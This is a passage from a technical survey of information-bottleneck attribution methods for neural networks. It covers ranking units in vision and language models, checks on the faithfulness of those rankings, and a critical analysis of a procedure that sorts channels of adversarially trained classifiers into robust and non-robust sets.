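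CoIBA cannot rank feature units because it gives every dimension of a patch the same noise. Hong and colleagues chose this because the same dimension can represent different things at different layers, so sharing one noise level for it across layers would make little sense. They also report that uniform noise gave more faithful maps. A ranking of units across several layers should therefore use separate noise levels for each layer.

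### Training a network with the bottleneck in place

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) points out that all the methods that freeze the weights study a network under noise that was absent from its training. IBA reduces this problem by matching the usual mean and variance, but a network may still react to the noise in ways that do not reflect its normal operation.

Murphy instead trains a vision transformer with bottlenecks on its attention heads from the start. Attention heads are the components that pass information between patches. The network has 12 layers with three heads each, and each of the 36 bottlenecks turns a head's message into a noisy Gaussian code. Murphy trains the whole network with the usual bottleneck objective, with a standard Gaussian as the reference for every code.

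β determines how many heads are active, meaning they send more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation images. All 36 heads are active at β = 0.01, 14 at β = 1, four at β = 4, and one at β = 10. On a 100-class image collection, accuracy ranges from 69.2% for a network without attention to 78.2% for an unmodified one. Sending even about one nat for every ten patches adds one to two percentage points over the network without attention.

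Because so few heads were active, Murphy could study what they do. The last head to remain active seems to mark patches that recur elsewhere in the image. When Murphy pasted 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into a photograph, the head's message for that patch shifted further each time. All three networks trained with β = 10 from different random starting points had a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

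The noise here is part of the network's normal operation, so Murphy's objection to the other methods does not apply. But the ranking applies only to the network trained this way. Under the severe limit at β = 10, the surviving head carries the information that is most useful relative to its penalty. An ordinary vision transformer has no such limit and may rely more on other signals. Each value of β also requires training a new network.

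### Finding circuits in language models

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to carry out a particular task. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) look for circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, while keeping its weights fixed. They use IBA's noise rule with one λ per attention head, shared by all examples of a task, and keep the heads with the highest λ. A second version uses one λ for each connection between components.

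The prediction loss compares the noisy network's output with the original network's full output rather than a given label, so, unlike in IBA, the tuning does not favour noise that corrects the network's mistakes. For the information loss, IBA sums separate scores, whereas this method's published formula adds up the noise shares of all components before taking a logarithm. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this formula against the released code.

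Bian and colleagues use two tasks as tests. In one, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for both tasks, so the rankings could be compared with those circuits.

On the names task, IBCircuit recovered the known heads better than three other methods. It also preserved the preference for "Mary" better when only a few heads remained, though the other methods did better with more than 90 heads. On the years task, ACDC, which removes components one at a time and checks the effect, recovered the known circuit better than IBCircuit. ACDC also did better when few heads remained, and the two methods were about equal with more than 70. Bian and colleagues suggest that the years task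 is harder for IBCircuit because it has many correct answers.

IBCircuit did better with connections, beating the competing methods on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 connections, it preserved performance on the names task better than a fast gradient-based method did with 30,000 to 70,000 connections kept.

Most of the ranking's quality seems to come from the prediction loss. On the names task, recovery of known heads was much worse without the prediction loss, but only slightly worse without the information loss.

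With a shared λ, a head that is essential for only one example in a hundred can rank low, because noise on that head barely raises the average prediction loss. IBA, fitted to that one example, could rank the head high.

### Choosing a method

IBA is still the most direct way to find out which of the 512 units the prediction "dog" depends on in one photograph. To rank the same units for dog photographs in general, we could use IBCircuit's design and give each channel one λ shared across all the photographs. VIBNet is suitable for making a network smaller, and the entropy score for comparing layers or networks.

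| Method | Where the noise goes | What stays fixed | What a score covers | What high noise means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | Activations in one layer | Weights and label | One input | The prediction can do without this signal |
| VIBNet (Dai and colleagues) | All units, by multiplication | Nothing | Whole dataset | If high relative to μ, the retrained network can lose the unit |
| Entropy score (Cheng and colleagues) | Regions of the input | Weights and, nearly, an internal feature | One input | The layer hardly reacts to the region |
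| InputIBA (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Pixels | Weights and label | One input | The prediction can do without the pixel |
| IBA for BERT (*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*) | Token vectors after one layer | Weights and label | One input | The prediction can do without this signal |
| CoIBA (Hong and colleagues) | Whole patches at several layers | Weights and label | One input | None of these layers needs the patch's signal |
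| Trained bottlenecks (Murphy) | Messages from attention heads | Nothing | One patch, or the dataset if averaged | The head sends almost nothing |
| IBCircuit (Bian and colleagues) | Attention heads or connections | Weights and original output | One task | The task can do without the component |

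## Checking an importance ranking

IBA's tuning returns a score for every unit, whether or not the score reflects anything the network does. We should therefore test a ranking of the 512 units before reading it as an explanation of "dog". Schulz and colleagues ran four checks in 2020, on ResNet-50 and on a VGG-16 trained on large photographs. All four test heatmaps, which sum the scores over channels, so none tests an order of units directly. Three of the four can be adapted to units with small changes.

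### Randomising the weights

If a map explains a network, randomising the network's weights should change the map. The check replaces the last layer's weights with random values and computes the map again, then repeats this layer by layer towards the input. A similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, compares each new map with the original. On 200 photographs, randomising the last layer alone lowered the average similarity of IBA's maps by about 0.4. Guided Backpropagation, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards, produced similar maps even when a large part of the network was random.

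Some of IBA's remaining similarity probably comes from how its score is calculated. The closed-form score rises with an activation's distance from its usual mean. That distance depends only on the layers before the noise, so randomising the last layer doesn't change it.

The randomisation check catches only methods that ignore the network. A ranking based on some arbitrary scrambling of the weights would easily pass without explaining anything. To run the check on units, we can use a rank correlation to compare the order of the 512 scores before and after randomisation.

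### Removing parts of the photograph

Tile removal tests whether the prediction depends on the high-scoring regions. Schulz and colleagues cut each photograph into tiles, ranked the tiles by score, and replaced them one by one with a constant value, once starting with the highest-ranked tiles and once with the lowest. They rescaled the network's probability for the label so that 1 is its average on intact photographs and 0 its average on fully degraded ones. Plotting this value as tiles are replaced gives one curve for each order, and the result is the area between the curves, or the average gap over the whole process. If half the tiles are gone and the value is 0.9 when the lowest-ranked tiles were removed first and 0.2 when the highest-ranked were, the gap at that point is 0.7.

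They removed tiles in both orders because a network can fail for trivial reasons. When the highest-ranked tiles are removed first, a method can score well by finding tiles that disrupt the network's prediction, even if those tiles contain nothing meaningful. Removing the lowest-ranked tiles first instead tests whether the method finds regions that are enough for the prediction.

The bounding-box check uses hand-drawn boxes around the labelled object. If a box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 photographs whose boxes covered less than a third of the image.

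| Check (2020) | IBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles of 8 × 8, ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.565 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 14 × 14, ResNet-50 | 0.571 | 0.577 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 8 × 8, VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.555 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 14 × 14, VGG-16 | 0.585 | 0.576 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Bounding boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Bounding boxes, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 (layer-wise relevance propagation) |

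Grad-CAM builds a map from the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines this map with Guided Backpropagation. A random ranking scores 0.000 on tiles and 0.167 on boxes.

The tile results are weaker evidence than they look because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on this same measure, while the competing methods ran with the settings their creators had suggested. A lead of 0.007 after such tuning means little. The tuning did not use the boxes, where the lead is 0.152 on both networks.

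But a box records where a person sees the object, and the network may rely on other parts of the image. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive that a network might recognise by the tracks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed InputIBA, add that the box score doesn't measure how the rest of the map is spread. If a box holds 100 pixels and two maps each put 60 of their top 100 inside it, both score 0.60, even if one map is blank elsewhere and the other marks half the photograph. On the replacement measure they designed, Guided Backpropagation beat IBA by 0.421 to 0.356, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. Good localisation is therefore poor evidence of a good explanation. The box check also has no counterpart for units, because nobody has marked which units a network ought to use for dogs.

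We can adapt tile removal to units by switching off the 512 units in order of rank, first from the top and then from the bottom, and plotting the probability of "dog" each time. Bau and colleagues did much the same with their ski-resort units. Sensible controls are to switch the units off in random order and in order of activation strength.

### Correlating scores with damage

Sensitivity-n tests the size of the scores rather than their ranking. It sets n randomly chosen pixels to zero, measures how far the network's output for the label falls, and correlates the fall with the total score of the removed pixels. Schulz and colleagues used 100 random sets for each n and 1,000 photographs. With single pixels, every method's correlation stayed below about 0.1, too low to tell the methods apart. With 8 × 8 tiles, the correlations rose to about 0.3, and IBA had the highest correlation on both networks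 once the removed tiles covered more than 2% of the photograph.

Even the best of these correlations is modest, partly because the test assumes that the damage from removing two things equals the sum of their scores. This assumption fails if either of two tiles is enough for the model to predict "dog". Removing one tile then does nothing, but removing both destroys the prediction, so each score would have to be zero while their sum was large.

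### Later tests

When a check removes pixels, the network's output may change because the image is strange. A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything the network saw in training. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area also reveals information. If we cut a dog out along its outline, the hole is still shaped like a dog. They report that this information strongly affects the results, and that different removal tests rank methods in conflicting orders.

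Retraining the network on the degraded photographs avoids testing it on a kind of image it never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. When they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. With IBA's order it dropped much earlier, so IBA had found pixels that matter. Grad-CAM did slightly better than IBA, and they attribute this to its smoother maps. However, the retrained network may rely on different pixels than the original did.

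A cleaner test uses a network whose workings are known in advance. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally. IBA passed their test for evidence in favour of the label and was the most faithful of the three smooth methods they compared, but it could not mark the pixels of competing colours, which count against the label.

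They also used this network to test the tests. They ranked several methods by how well each recovered the known answer, and compared that ranking with the ones that removal tests gave:

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restoring the top pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removing the top pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
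| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The figures are rank correlations. A trained network is probably more like the right-hand column, where the insertion test is useless. So small differences in tile removal or Sensitivity-n in the 2020 results are not enough to choose between methods.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained network unchanged and generated test images instead. They optimised patches on a background of random noise until each had a chosen effect on the output. One test used a patch designed to have no effect on the label in question and measured how much credit each method gave it. IBA scored 0.211, where lower is better. Only Grad-CAM (0.135) and Extremal Perturbations (0.047), which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, did better. Integrated gradients scored 0.534.

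Overall, IBA has held up well on photographs, but the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Ashkan Khakzar co-wrote the InputIBA paper, *AttributionLab* and *Do Explanations Explain?*, so these tests are independent of Schulz's team but not of each other. They also score regions of an image rather than units, so a published ranking of units still needs its own removal curves.

### Two units with the same evidence

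Suppose units A and B both detect dog ears, and the next layer recognises a dog if at least one of their activations arrives with little added noise. Each activation lies two standard deviations from its mean, so passing it at λ = 0.9 takes 4.94 bits (3.43 nats). Let β be 0.1, and let the prediction loss be 0.02 when the layer recognises the dog and 2.30 when it doesn't.

| What passes | Prediction loss | β × information loss | Total |
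|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| A only | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| B only | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The objective is lowest when exactly one unit passes, and equally low whichever unit it is, so chance decides which gets 4.94 bits and which gets 0. A score of 0 for B is correct in that the network can do without B, and another run may just as correctly give A the 0, but the network needs at least one of them. Removing one unit at a time from the original network doesn't reveal this either, because each removal changes nothing and both units look dispensable.

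The outcome changes if the next layer adds the two signals. At λ = 0.5, A and B use 1.18 bits each, or 2.36 together, and their sum lies 2 standard deviations from its usual value, with noise of 0.71. Passing A alone at λ = 0.9 uses 4.94 bits, and the sum lies only 1.8 standard deviations from its usual value, with noise of 1.0. Optimizing the objective therefore splits the information between A and B, and both units get low scores, even though the ears matter as much as before.

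Khakzar and colleagues tested redundancy with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output. Across many images, they correlated the credit each method gave one patch with the credit it gave the other. IBA's correlation was −0.223, so it tended to credit one patch at the expense of the other. Extremal Perturbations showed this tendency much more strongly, at −0.680. A method that credits both patches isn't necessarily better. Guided Backpropagation had the highest correlation, 0.703, but it also gives a lot of credit to patches with no effect.

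The same failure occurs in medical images. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) reports that IBA beat Grad-CAM at locating signs of Covid-19 but tended to underestimate the region responsible for the diagnosis. The paper attributes this to the objective, which favors keeping as little information as possible. Schulz and colleagues likewise expect IBA to discard some of the evidence when a photograph contains several objects of the same class.

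We can find hidden backup units by fixing the top-ranked units at λ = 0 and tuning again. If the network still predicts "dog", the units that have risen in the new ranking are the backups. This takes less computation than testing the removal of each pair, since 512 units form 130,816 pairs.

### Different β, layer or seed

β has a larger effect on the number of bits than on the order of regions. In the ResNet-50 results of Schulz and colleagues, raising β from 1/k to 10/k cut the mean information loss from 0.248 to 0.098. The tile score hardly moved (0.573 to 0.572) and the box score rose from 0.606 to 0.620. At 100/k the scores fell to 0.534 and 0.574, and the network's accuracy with the noise in place was only 42.7%. So a claim like "this unit passes on 3 bits" needs its β stated next to it, while a ranking may survive a tenfold change. Whether the order of units is as stable as the order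 of regions is an open question, and a few runs with different β would answer it for a given network.

The choice of layer has a less consistent effect. When Khakzar and colleagues moved the noise from the earliest to the deepest of four positions in a ResNet, the credit given to patches with no effect fell from 0.315 to 0.211, so they recommend deep layers. But in another of their tests, with a single patch in the image, the deepest position was the worst of the four.

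Random noise also makes runs differ. Schulz and colleagues describe the variation between heatmaps as slight, but Zhu and colleagues warn of many local optima. Repeating the tuning with, say, ten seeds shows how much the ranking varies, and units whose order keeps changing should count as tied.

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove both β and the randomness. Their method multiplies the whole layer by a single λ and lowers it from 1 to 0. Each unit's score is the change in output that flows through it along the way:

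A = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂z̃) · (∂z̃/∂λ) dλ, with z̃ = λz.

F is the output to be explained and z is the unit's activation. The scores can be negative, so they can mark evidence against a label. But without the noise, the formula is just integrated gradients applied to an internal layer, with zero as the starting point. The scores are no longer in bits, and a score of zero no longer guarantees that the network can do without the unit.

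The method's results also depend on its settings. On ImageNet photographs paired with text, layer 3 gave the best image maps as measured by confidence drop, where lower is better (0.69, against 0.90 for layer 9), but layer 9 was far better for the text (0.42, against 2.37 for layer 3). On another dataset, the text result worsened from 0.21 to 0.47 as the number of steps in the integral rose from 5 to 20, although more steps should only make the integral more accurate.

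### Noise unlike any real activation

IBA draws the noise for every entry separately, but real activations are correlated. A channel that responds to fur is high across a whole patch of fur, whereas injected noise varies from one position to the next, and the later layers have never received a fur channel with that pattern. If the pattern itself disrupts the later layers, the optimiser will keep noise out of the unit, and the unit will get a high score regardless of the signal it carries.

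We can test for this by replacing the unit's whole grid of activations with its grid from a randomly chosen photograph. The new grid carries no information about the dog but looks like an ordinary activation. If the prediction holds after the swap but fails under the noise, the unit's high score came from the noise.

### Forced explanations

IBA needs a label and can run with any label. Given "truck" for the dog photograph, it suppresses the evidence for a dog, keeps whatever favours a truck, and returns a ranking that looks like any other. A forced explanation is a map or ranking produced for a label that does not fit the input.

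Khakzar and colleagues generated an image with a single patch that supported one label and had no effect on another, then computed an explanation for each label. The patch should have received no credit for the second label, but IBA tended to mark it anyway. The correlation between the credit for the two labels was 0.295, where lower is better. Seven of the other eight methods did worse (0.68 to 0.98), and Grad-CAM did better (0.050). When the image contained a patch for each label, IBA mostly switched to the right one. So IBA responds to the label when the image contains evidence for it, but otherwise tends to credit whatever evidence is there.

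For a classifier, a simple safeguard is to record the probability the network gave the label before any noise was added. If the network predicted "dog" and gave "truck" a probability of 0.001, a ranking tuned for "truck" describes how the network could be made to predict "truck", not why it predicted "dog". It also helps to tune the noise for two or three wrong labels and compare the rankings. Units that rank high for every label are not specific evidence for "dog". The sorting of units into robust and brittle sets also depends on the label.

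### Mismatched images and captions

The problem is harder to spot with image–text models. These models turn a photograph and a caption into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They have no set of classes, so the caption takes the place of the label. Many captions collected from the web are wrong, and IBA-style methods produce a map for those too.

*TIB* analyses this failure and proposes a remedy, the Tempered Information Bottleneck. It assumes that a share φ of the pairs match and the rest do not, with a hidden variable S recording which is which. The part of the objective that rewards information about the caption then splits exactly:

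I(Z;Y) = φ · I_match(Z;Y) + (1 − φ) · I_mismatch(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y;S).

The first term rewards real correspondence between photograph and caption. The second rewards accidental patterns in mismatched pairs, and the third covers dependence that arises from mixing the two groups. If 70% of pairs match, and matching pairs have 2 bits of information while mismatched pairs have 0.5, the first two terms are 1.4 and 0.15 bits, so mismatched pairs contribute about a tenth of their sum.

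The equation follows correctly from the definitions, but it explains little on its own because it describes an average over a dataset, while the experiments tune the noise for each pair separately. For a single mismatched pair, the simpler explanation is that the objective rewards agreement with the given caption.

The remedy lets the method give up on a bad pair. A small added network predicts a variance σ² for each pair, and the loss becomes

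(d/2) · ln σ² + ‖y − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²) + β · D_KL.

Here y is the caption's list of d numbers, and μ(z) is the prediction of y from the noisy image representation. A high σ² reduces the weight on fitting the caption, and the logarithm stops σ² from growing without limit. For a fixed prediction, the best σ² equals the average squared error per number. If this error is 0.9 for one pair and 0.1 for another, fitting the caption has only a ninth as much weight in the first pair's mask optimization as in the second's. The information loss keeps its full weight, so it dominates for a pair with a large error, and the map fades. The predicted σ also scales the injected noise, so unreliable pairs receive more noise.

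Another setting, α, multiplies the fitting terms by σ^(2α) to keep training stable, but this counteracts the remedy. The ninefold difference shrinks to threefold at α = 0.5 and disappears at α = 1.

To test the method, *TIB* compares maps with hand-marked objects, using correct captions, captions with details left out, and captions with one detail replaced by a wrong one. The figures are the overlap between map and object in percent, averaged over five seeds:

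| Caption | Tempered bottleneck | Ordinary bottleneck (M2IB) | Method of Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.3 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Details missing | 14.2 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| One detail wrong | 11.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

The tempered version also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with 2 for the ordinary bottleneck. Still, an overlap of 16% is low, and a caption with one wrong detail mostly fits its photograph. The evidence for completely mismatched pairs, where the map should be blank, comes from example images.

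The results do seem to depend on the predicted variance. Fixing it at a constant value made them worse for all three kinds of caption, and reversing it, so that unreliable pairs counted most, hurt results most for the two flawed kinds. The variance can also at least partly distinguish difficult captions from wrong ones. With more tuning steps, it fell for correct captions with obscure wording but stayed high for wrong ones.

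On ordinary web data, the gains are smaller and inconsistent. When only the marked image regions remained, the model's confidence rose for 41.2% of one set of photographs, compared with 37.2% with the ordinary bottleneck. In the corresponding test on captions, confidence fell less with the ordinary bottleneck (0.90, compared with 1.10). Because the noise level now depends on the photograph, the noise can also carry information about it, according to the paper's appendix.

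## Sorting units into robust and non-robust sets

Knowing which units the prediction "dog" depends on does not tell us which of them an attacker could exploit. Kim and colleagues presented a procedure for finding the exploitable ones at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. For one photograph and its correct label, it runs as follows:

1. Take an adversarially trained classifier, freeze its weights, and compute the channels of its last convolutional layer.
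2. Measure the variance of each channel, which is its inherent variation.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every channel and tune the noise levels with a bottleneck objective.
4. Set a threshold equal to the largest inherent variation of any channel.
5. Label a channel robust if its tolerated noise exceeds the threshold and non-robust otherwise, and build a mask for each set.

### The network and the layer

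Kim and colleagues train VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer classifier with unusually many channels per layer, on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes). They use the PGD training method of Mądry and colleagues, with ten attack steps per image and a limit of 0.03 on each pixel's change, close to the usual 8/255.

The procedure starts from an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one uses any pattern that predicts the label, brittle or not, so a unit's usefulness for the prediction can't separate robust units from non-robust ones. The procedure failed in tests on ordinarily trained networks, where the units labelled non-robust classified images better than those labelled robust. It therefore needs a network whose training has already discouraged brittle features, and it cannot diagnose an ordinary classifier.

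They choose the last convolutional layer because later layers represent higher-level concepts, and they leave earlier layers to future work. In *Robust Proxy*, Lee and Ro (2023) restate the procedure and add that this layer's features discriminate better between classes. (Ro worked on both papers.) Tuning at a late layer also takes little compute, since only the few layers after it have to run again at each step.

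### Measuring the inherent variation

The paper is least clear about how to compute the variance in step 2. In the pseudocode, the input is one image with its label, the layer's output has C channels of height H and width W, and the variance has one value per channel. Each value is therefore probably the variance over the positions in that channel for that one image.

The main text, however, describes the largest inherent variation as the "maximal variation with respect to the changes of the given image". That sounds like the variance of a channel as the image changes. We would have to estimate this variance from many images or many altered copies of one.

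These two quantities can differ a lot. In VGG-16, a channel of the last convolutional layer has only four positions for a CIFAR-10 photograph. If a channel's activation is 3 at all four, its variance over positions is 0, even if its activation is 0 for most other photographs. If the activations are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 3. Variance over positions therefore measures how localised a pattern is in this photograph, and the threshold would come from the most sharply localised channel. With so few positions, the choice of formula also matters, since dividing by n − 1 instead of n raises the variance in the second example from 3 to 4.

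A channel with no variation also causes a problem because the information loss contains the logarithm of σ²/σ_z², which is infinite when σ_z is 0. The IBA library sets a minimum standard deviation, but the pseudocode of Kim and colleagues doesn't, so anyone implementing the method needs to add one. The information loss will then pull the channel's noise towards this tiny value, so the channel will probably end up in the non-robust set even if it plays no part in the prediction.

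### Tuning the noise

Kim and colleagues add noise without fading the signal, with one noise level σ per channel. They tune σ to minimise

−Y log f_l+(f_l(X) + σ·ε) + β · ½ Σ [σ_z²/σ² + log(σ²/σ_z²) − 1],

where Y marks the correct label, σ_z² is a channel's inherent variation, and the sum runs over the channels. The first part is the prediction loss. The second is the KL divergence between two Gaussians centred on the same activation, one with the channel's inherent variation and the other with the injected noise.

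Alemi and colleagues put the noise into p(z|x). Kim and colleagues give p(z|x) the inherent variation and put the tuned noise into the reference q(z), which they centre on each image's activation. With this reference, the KL term does not bound the information a unit transmits. Kim and colleagues say the term is meant to make the noisy features resemble the original ones. This description fits the formula better, because the term is zero when the noise variance equals the inherent variation.

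For a channel with inherent variation 0.2, for example, the information loss is zero when the noise variance is 0.2 and ½(0.143 + 1.946 − 1) = 0.54 nats when it is 1.4. Minimizing the information loss alone would make every channel's noise variance equal to its inherent variation. The noise variance ends up far above that value only if the prediction loss raises it.

Kim and colleagues explain that at β = 0 the noisy features can also hold information that is unimportant for the label, while a very large β concentrates on compression and no longer picks out the important features. They chose its value from a sweep that compared how accurately the two sets of units classify images:

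| β | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The tuning takes 200 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent could make σ negative, so the tuning adjusts an unrestricted number σ⁻ and computes σ = log(1 + exp(σ⁻)), the softplus function, which is always positive. Every σ⁻ starts at 0, so every channel starts with σ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is a noise variance of 0.48. If the gradient keeps the same sign, 200 steps can move σ⁻ to about 20 or −20, so the starting point hardly limits the result.

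The pseudocode draws the noise once per step, whereas IBA averages over ten draws. Using a single draw makes the gradient less steady. This matters more for sorting channels than for ranking them, because a small change in the noise can move a channel across the threshold.

### The threshold and the two masks

After the tuning, Kim and colleagues compare each channel's noise level with a single threshold, T = max(σ_z²), which they call the maximum tolerance. They reason that T is the largest variation a change of image produces in this layer, so a channel that can take more noise than T without changing the prediction must be highly predictive. If a channel takes less, they regard its small noise level as a strict limit that the noise must not exceed if the prediction is to stay the same.

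Suppose a layer has four channels with these made-up values:

| Channel | Inherent variation | Tolerated noise | Ratio | Above T = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7.0 | Yes, robust |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No, non-robust |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.06 | Yes, robust |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | No, non-robust |

The robust mask is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the non-robust mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the channels by each mask splits the representation into two parts that add up to the original. If the channels held the single activations 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.1, the robust part would be (2.0, 0, 0.8, 0) and the non-robust part would be (0, 1.5, 0, 1.1). We can then feed either part to the rest of the network and see the resulting prediction.

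Channel 4 tolerates more noise than its own inherent variation, and by a wider margin than channel 3, but only channel 3 counts as robust under the common threshold. If we compared each channel with its own inherent variation, channels 1, 3 and 4 would all pass. A single channel with high inherent variation can also raise the common threshold for all the others. If the layer had a fifth channel with an inherent variation of 2.0, T would rise to 2.0 and channels 1 to 4 would all be non-robust, although they hadn't changed. Such an outlier is likely in a layer with 512 channels.

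The labels also depend on the scale of the network's activations. If we double channel 4's activations and halve the weights applied to them, the network computes the same function. Channel 4's inherent variation rises fourfold to 1.6. Its tolerated noise also rises fourfold, to 2.0, because both parts of the objective depend only on the noise relative to the signal. T is now 1.6, so channel 4 becomes robust and channels 1 and 3 become non-robust. This kind of rescaling does not affect the entropy score of Cheng and colleagues. Comparing each channel's tolerated noise with its own variation would also remove the problem here, since the ratios stay the same.

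Channel 3 is a borderline case. Its σ is 0.975, which gives a noise variance of about 0.95, and one full step of 0.1 in σ⁻ changes that variance by about 0.12. One unlucky draw near the end of the tuning could therefore lower the variance to 0.83, below the threshold. As with IBA, it makes sense to repeat the tuning with several random seeds and treat channels that switch between the robust and non-robust sets as undecided.

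### Why high tolerated noise is supposed to mean robustness

Kim and colleagues start from Ilyas and colleagues' idea that a robust feature stays correlated with the label under attack. They note that the correlation E[Y · f(X)] at the network's output can be written as a covariance, Cov(Y, f(X)). They call this a variance measure, so they treat the noise variance as the corresponding measure inside the network. They conclude that a unit can predict the label robustly if it is still highly predictive despite a lot of noise.

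The step from covariance to noise variance is a weak analogy. If the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely and a unit's activation equals the label, the covariance between activation and label is 1. Adding independent noise with a variance of 4 lowers the correlation coefficient from 1 to 0.45 but leaves the covariance at 1, so we cannot infer a unit's noise level from its covariance.

In Lee and Ro's simpler version, a large σ gives a channel a large capacity for variation, so it can withstand changes to its value, while a small σ leaves it brittle. This is easier to defend as an intuition, but it assumes that the tuning raises a channel's σ because the channel can withstand the noise.

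To connect the noise levels to attacks, Kim and colleagues use a Taylor approximation, which estimates how much a function changes when its input moves slightly. They separate the noise on the robust channels, σ_r, from the noise on the non-robust ones, σ_nr:

f_l+(f_l(X) + σ·ε) ≈ f_l+(f_l(X) + σ_r·ε) + Δ.

The first term on the right is the prediction with noise on the robust channels only. The error term Δ adds up, over the non-robust channels, the noise on each channel times the output's sensitivity to that channel:

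Δ = Σ over non-robust k of σ_k · ε_k · ∂f_l+/∂z_k.

They write Δ with a derivative with respect to the noise level, which is equivalent. In the example, channels 2 and 4 have σ of 0.55 and 0.71. Suppose raising their activations by 1 raises the output for "dog" by 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. If ε is −1 for both, Δ is −0.22 − 0.07 = −0.29. If we triple both noise levels, Δ becomes −0.87.

From this they argue that the prediction holds while σ_nr is small and becomes inaccurate once it rises. They assume that a strong attack raises σ_nr, pushing the variation of the non-robust channels past what they can tolerate, so the network misclassifies the image. An attacker can't set σ_nr directly because it is only a parameter of the analysis, so their own attack increases the other factor in Δ, the gradient on the non-robust channels.

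The algebra is sound for small noise, but it proves less than Kim and colleagues claim. It holds for any division of the channels, including a random one, so it cannot show that the robust channels are safe. That claim rests on their premise that noise on the robust channels does not harm the prediction. The approximation also becomes unreliable when σ_nr is large, which is the case the argument is about. The threshold does not guarantee that σ_nr is small, since channel 4 counts as non-robust even though its noise exceeds its own inherent variation.

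Random noise partly cancels out in Δ, whereas an attacker can push every channel in the harmful direction at once, as far as changes to the pixels allow. Δ does capture that a channel is dangerous when the output is sensitive to it and the attacker can move it far. The noise tuning doesn't directly measure either that sensitivity or how far the attacker can move the channel.

### How the noise is drawn

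The paper also doesn't specify whether to draw the noise once for a channel's whole grid or separately for each position. Each channel has one σ in either case. The formula allows both, though separate draws are the more usual reading.

For WideResNet-28-10, the choice between separate and shared noise draws could change the labels. On CIFAR-10, this network averages each channel over an 8 × 8 grid before its final layer. Averaging separate draws over the 64 positions divides the noise variance by 64, so a variance of 1.4 shrinks to about 0.02, while with one shared draw it stays at 1.4. Separate draws should therefore let a channel tolerate much more noise, even though the threshold stays the same.

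Neither follow-up paper resolves these questions. Lee and Ro list the inherent variations as "given parameters" without explaining how to compute them. Byung-Kwan Lee (not the Lee of *Robust Proxy*) co-wrote the 2021 paper and links to its code on his website. Anyone trying to reproduce the published sets should check how that code computes the variance, how it draws ε, and whether it sets a minimum on σ_z.

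### A continuous score instead of two sets

*Improving Channel Resilience for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from the study of attacks to a wireless system. One device computes the features of an image and sends them to another device, which classifies the image. The radio link has many subchannels of varying quality, and the system should send the most fragile units over the best subchannels. The set-up is close to the original, with a VGG-16 as the sender's network, 512 units, CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the tasks, and β = 0.3.

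They describe the same threshold, the largest inherent variation, but allocate subchannels using a score for each unit instead. The score is the unit's σ summed over all images of the task, divided by the total for all units. With the four channels from before and a single image, the scores are 0.35, 0.16, 0.29 and 0.21. Channel 2 has the lowest score, so it gets the best subchannel, followed by channel 4. A small change in σ changes a score only slightly, and one outlier can't change the labels of the whole layer. Summing over images also gives each unit one score for the task, whereas Kim and colleagues' method can label the same unit robust in one image and non-robust in the next. But the scores still depend on the scale of each unit's activations.

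Lyu and colleagues also reverse the KL divergence, so that the information loss becomes

½ Σ [σ²/σ_z² + log(σ_z²/σ²) − 1].

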